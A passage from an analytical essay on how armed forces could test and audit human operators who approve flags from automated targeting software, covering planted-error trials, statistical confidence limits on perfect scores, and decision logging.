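A force can give words like "sufficient" a definite meaning by testing its operators. Fraunhofer's TISA framework is named for trust, involvement and situation awareness, and testers could examine all three in a simulation of the truck case. To measure trust, they could ask the operator how many of the next hundred flags she expects to be right and compare her answer with the software's record. They could judge her involvement by whether she makes the radio call and whether the reply ever changes her decision. For situation awareness, they could freeze the simulation, blank the screen and ask her how old the picture was.

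Operators' opinions are useful but incomplete evidence when testing a human-machine team. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, a TNO-led group, asked health professionals to prioritise simulated patients with the help of a software agent. The professionals worked under time pressure and had too few resources to follow every medical guideline. They felt in control when they could soon see the consequences of their decisions, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, yet afterwards said they were useful. A force that only interviewed its operators could therefore spend money on features they would seldom use under time pressure.

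A more direct method is to plant wrong advice and count how often operators catch it. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it, and tells the screener afterwards it was a test.

An army could test operators with recorded drone footage of vehicles whose identity it has since established. Operators would have their usual screen, queue and deadline, and a colleague on the radio would take forty seconds to answer. The testers would plant wrong labels and old pictures, leave out some checks, and remove the frame from some hostile vehicles to test for errors of omission. They would also count the correct labels that operators rejected.

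If the testers randomly assigned operators to 45 seconds or five minutes per case, the commander could see how many more mistakes operators caught with the extra time. Repeating the trial with and without the seven-item record would show whether the record still helps at 45 seconds.

The proportion of planted errors in a trial affects what share of them operators catch. In the West Point experiment, half of the advice was wrong, but a good targeting program might be wrong once in fifty cases. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search simulated luggage images for targets. Participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. A trial with frequent errors would therefore probably make operators look more vigilant than they are in the field.

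Realistic test conditions are also hard to produce. According to a UN transcript, one delegation at the talks asked for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Testers can simulate jamming, fatigue and a long queue, but the operator still knows that the danger isn't real.

### What a perfect result proves

Suppose operators catch all of 100 planted errors. Their true failure rate, the share of wrong labels they would accept in the long run, could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in 100 is (1−p) multiplied by itself 100 times. The highest rate that would still produce such a result one time in twenty is given by

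$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

At 95 percent confidence, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. A single missed error would raise that limit to about 4.7 percent.

How serious this is depends on how many wrong labels the software produces. The table applies the limits to 1,000 flags in each of the two valleys described earlier. In one valley 18 percent of flags are wrong, and in the other 74 percent are.

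| Planted errors, all caught | Failure rate could be up to | Wrong flags accepted per 1,000, valley with 40% hostile | Wrong flags accepted per 1,000, valley with 5% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 5 | about 22 |
| 300 | 1% | about 2 | about 7 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

The same perfect score is thus much less reassuring in the quiet valley, where an operator could still approve attacks on about 22 harmless vehicles.

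Even these limits are too low if only a few people did the whole test. Suppose five operators each judged 20 planted errors, and people differ so much that 20 answers from one person are only as informative as one answer from each of seven people. The trial is then equivalent to 35 independent cases, and the limit rises from 3 percent to about 8 percent. The limits also don't cover kinds of error that the testers didn't think to plant.

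Larger trials take a lot of operators' time. If one case in twenty contains a planted error, a trial with 300 errors needs 6,000 cases. Operators would need 100 hours to judge them at one minute each, or 600 hours at six minutes each. An update that changes the software's typical mistakes could make much of that work obsolete. A force could reasonably repeat the full trial only for major updates and run a smaller one for the rest.

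### What forces would have to record

A trial can only predict how operators will behave in a war, so a force would also need records of real decisions. For each case, the log would have to preserve the screen as the operator saw it, including the age of the images, and record the software version and the threshold in use. It would also have to record when the case arrived, when she opened it, when she decided and how many cases were still waiting. It should also show which checks she made, what answers she got and who set her deadline.

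The force would then have to find out what each vehicle really was. If it investigated only the vehicles it had attacked, it would miss hostile vehicles that the operator rejected or the software failed to frame, so staff would also have to investigate a random sample of rejected and unframed vehicles. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have broken the law, but investigating only those incidents cannot show how often operators make mistakes.

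The most serious objection to such records is that an enemy who obtained them could learn which vehicles the software confuses and how high its threshold is, and design decoys accordingly. In September, Turkey stated for the record that the expert group's report should not require states to share source code or training data. But a force can keep detailed logs without publishing them. Inspectors or members of parliament with security clearance could examine them, and the force could release overall error rates after a delay. Outsiders would still have to trust the inspectors, and governments can withhold even a finished inquiry, as the wait for the Pentagon's review of the Minab strike shows.

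Records may also make operators cautious for the wrong reasons. An operator who expects the log to end her career might reject every doubtful target or record checks she barely made. Aviation authorities have reduced a similar problem by letting pilots report many of their mistakes confidentially, with some protection from punishment. An army could do the same for honest errors, but not for suspected war crimes, which it has a duty to investigate.

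Storing screens and times costs little, but reviewing the decisions takes a lot of staff time. A headquarters that makes 1,000 targeting decisions a day could check a random 2 percent of them, or 20 cases. At half an hour each, this would take ten hours of staff time a day. After fifteen days, the reviewers would have examined 300 decisions. If they found no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one decision in a hundred was wrong. This would hold only if they could establish whether each decision they checked was correct, which is difficult when a vehicle has burned or driven away.
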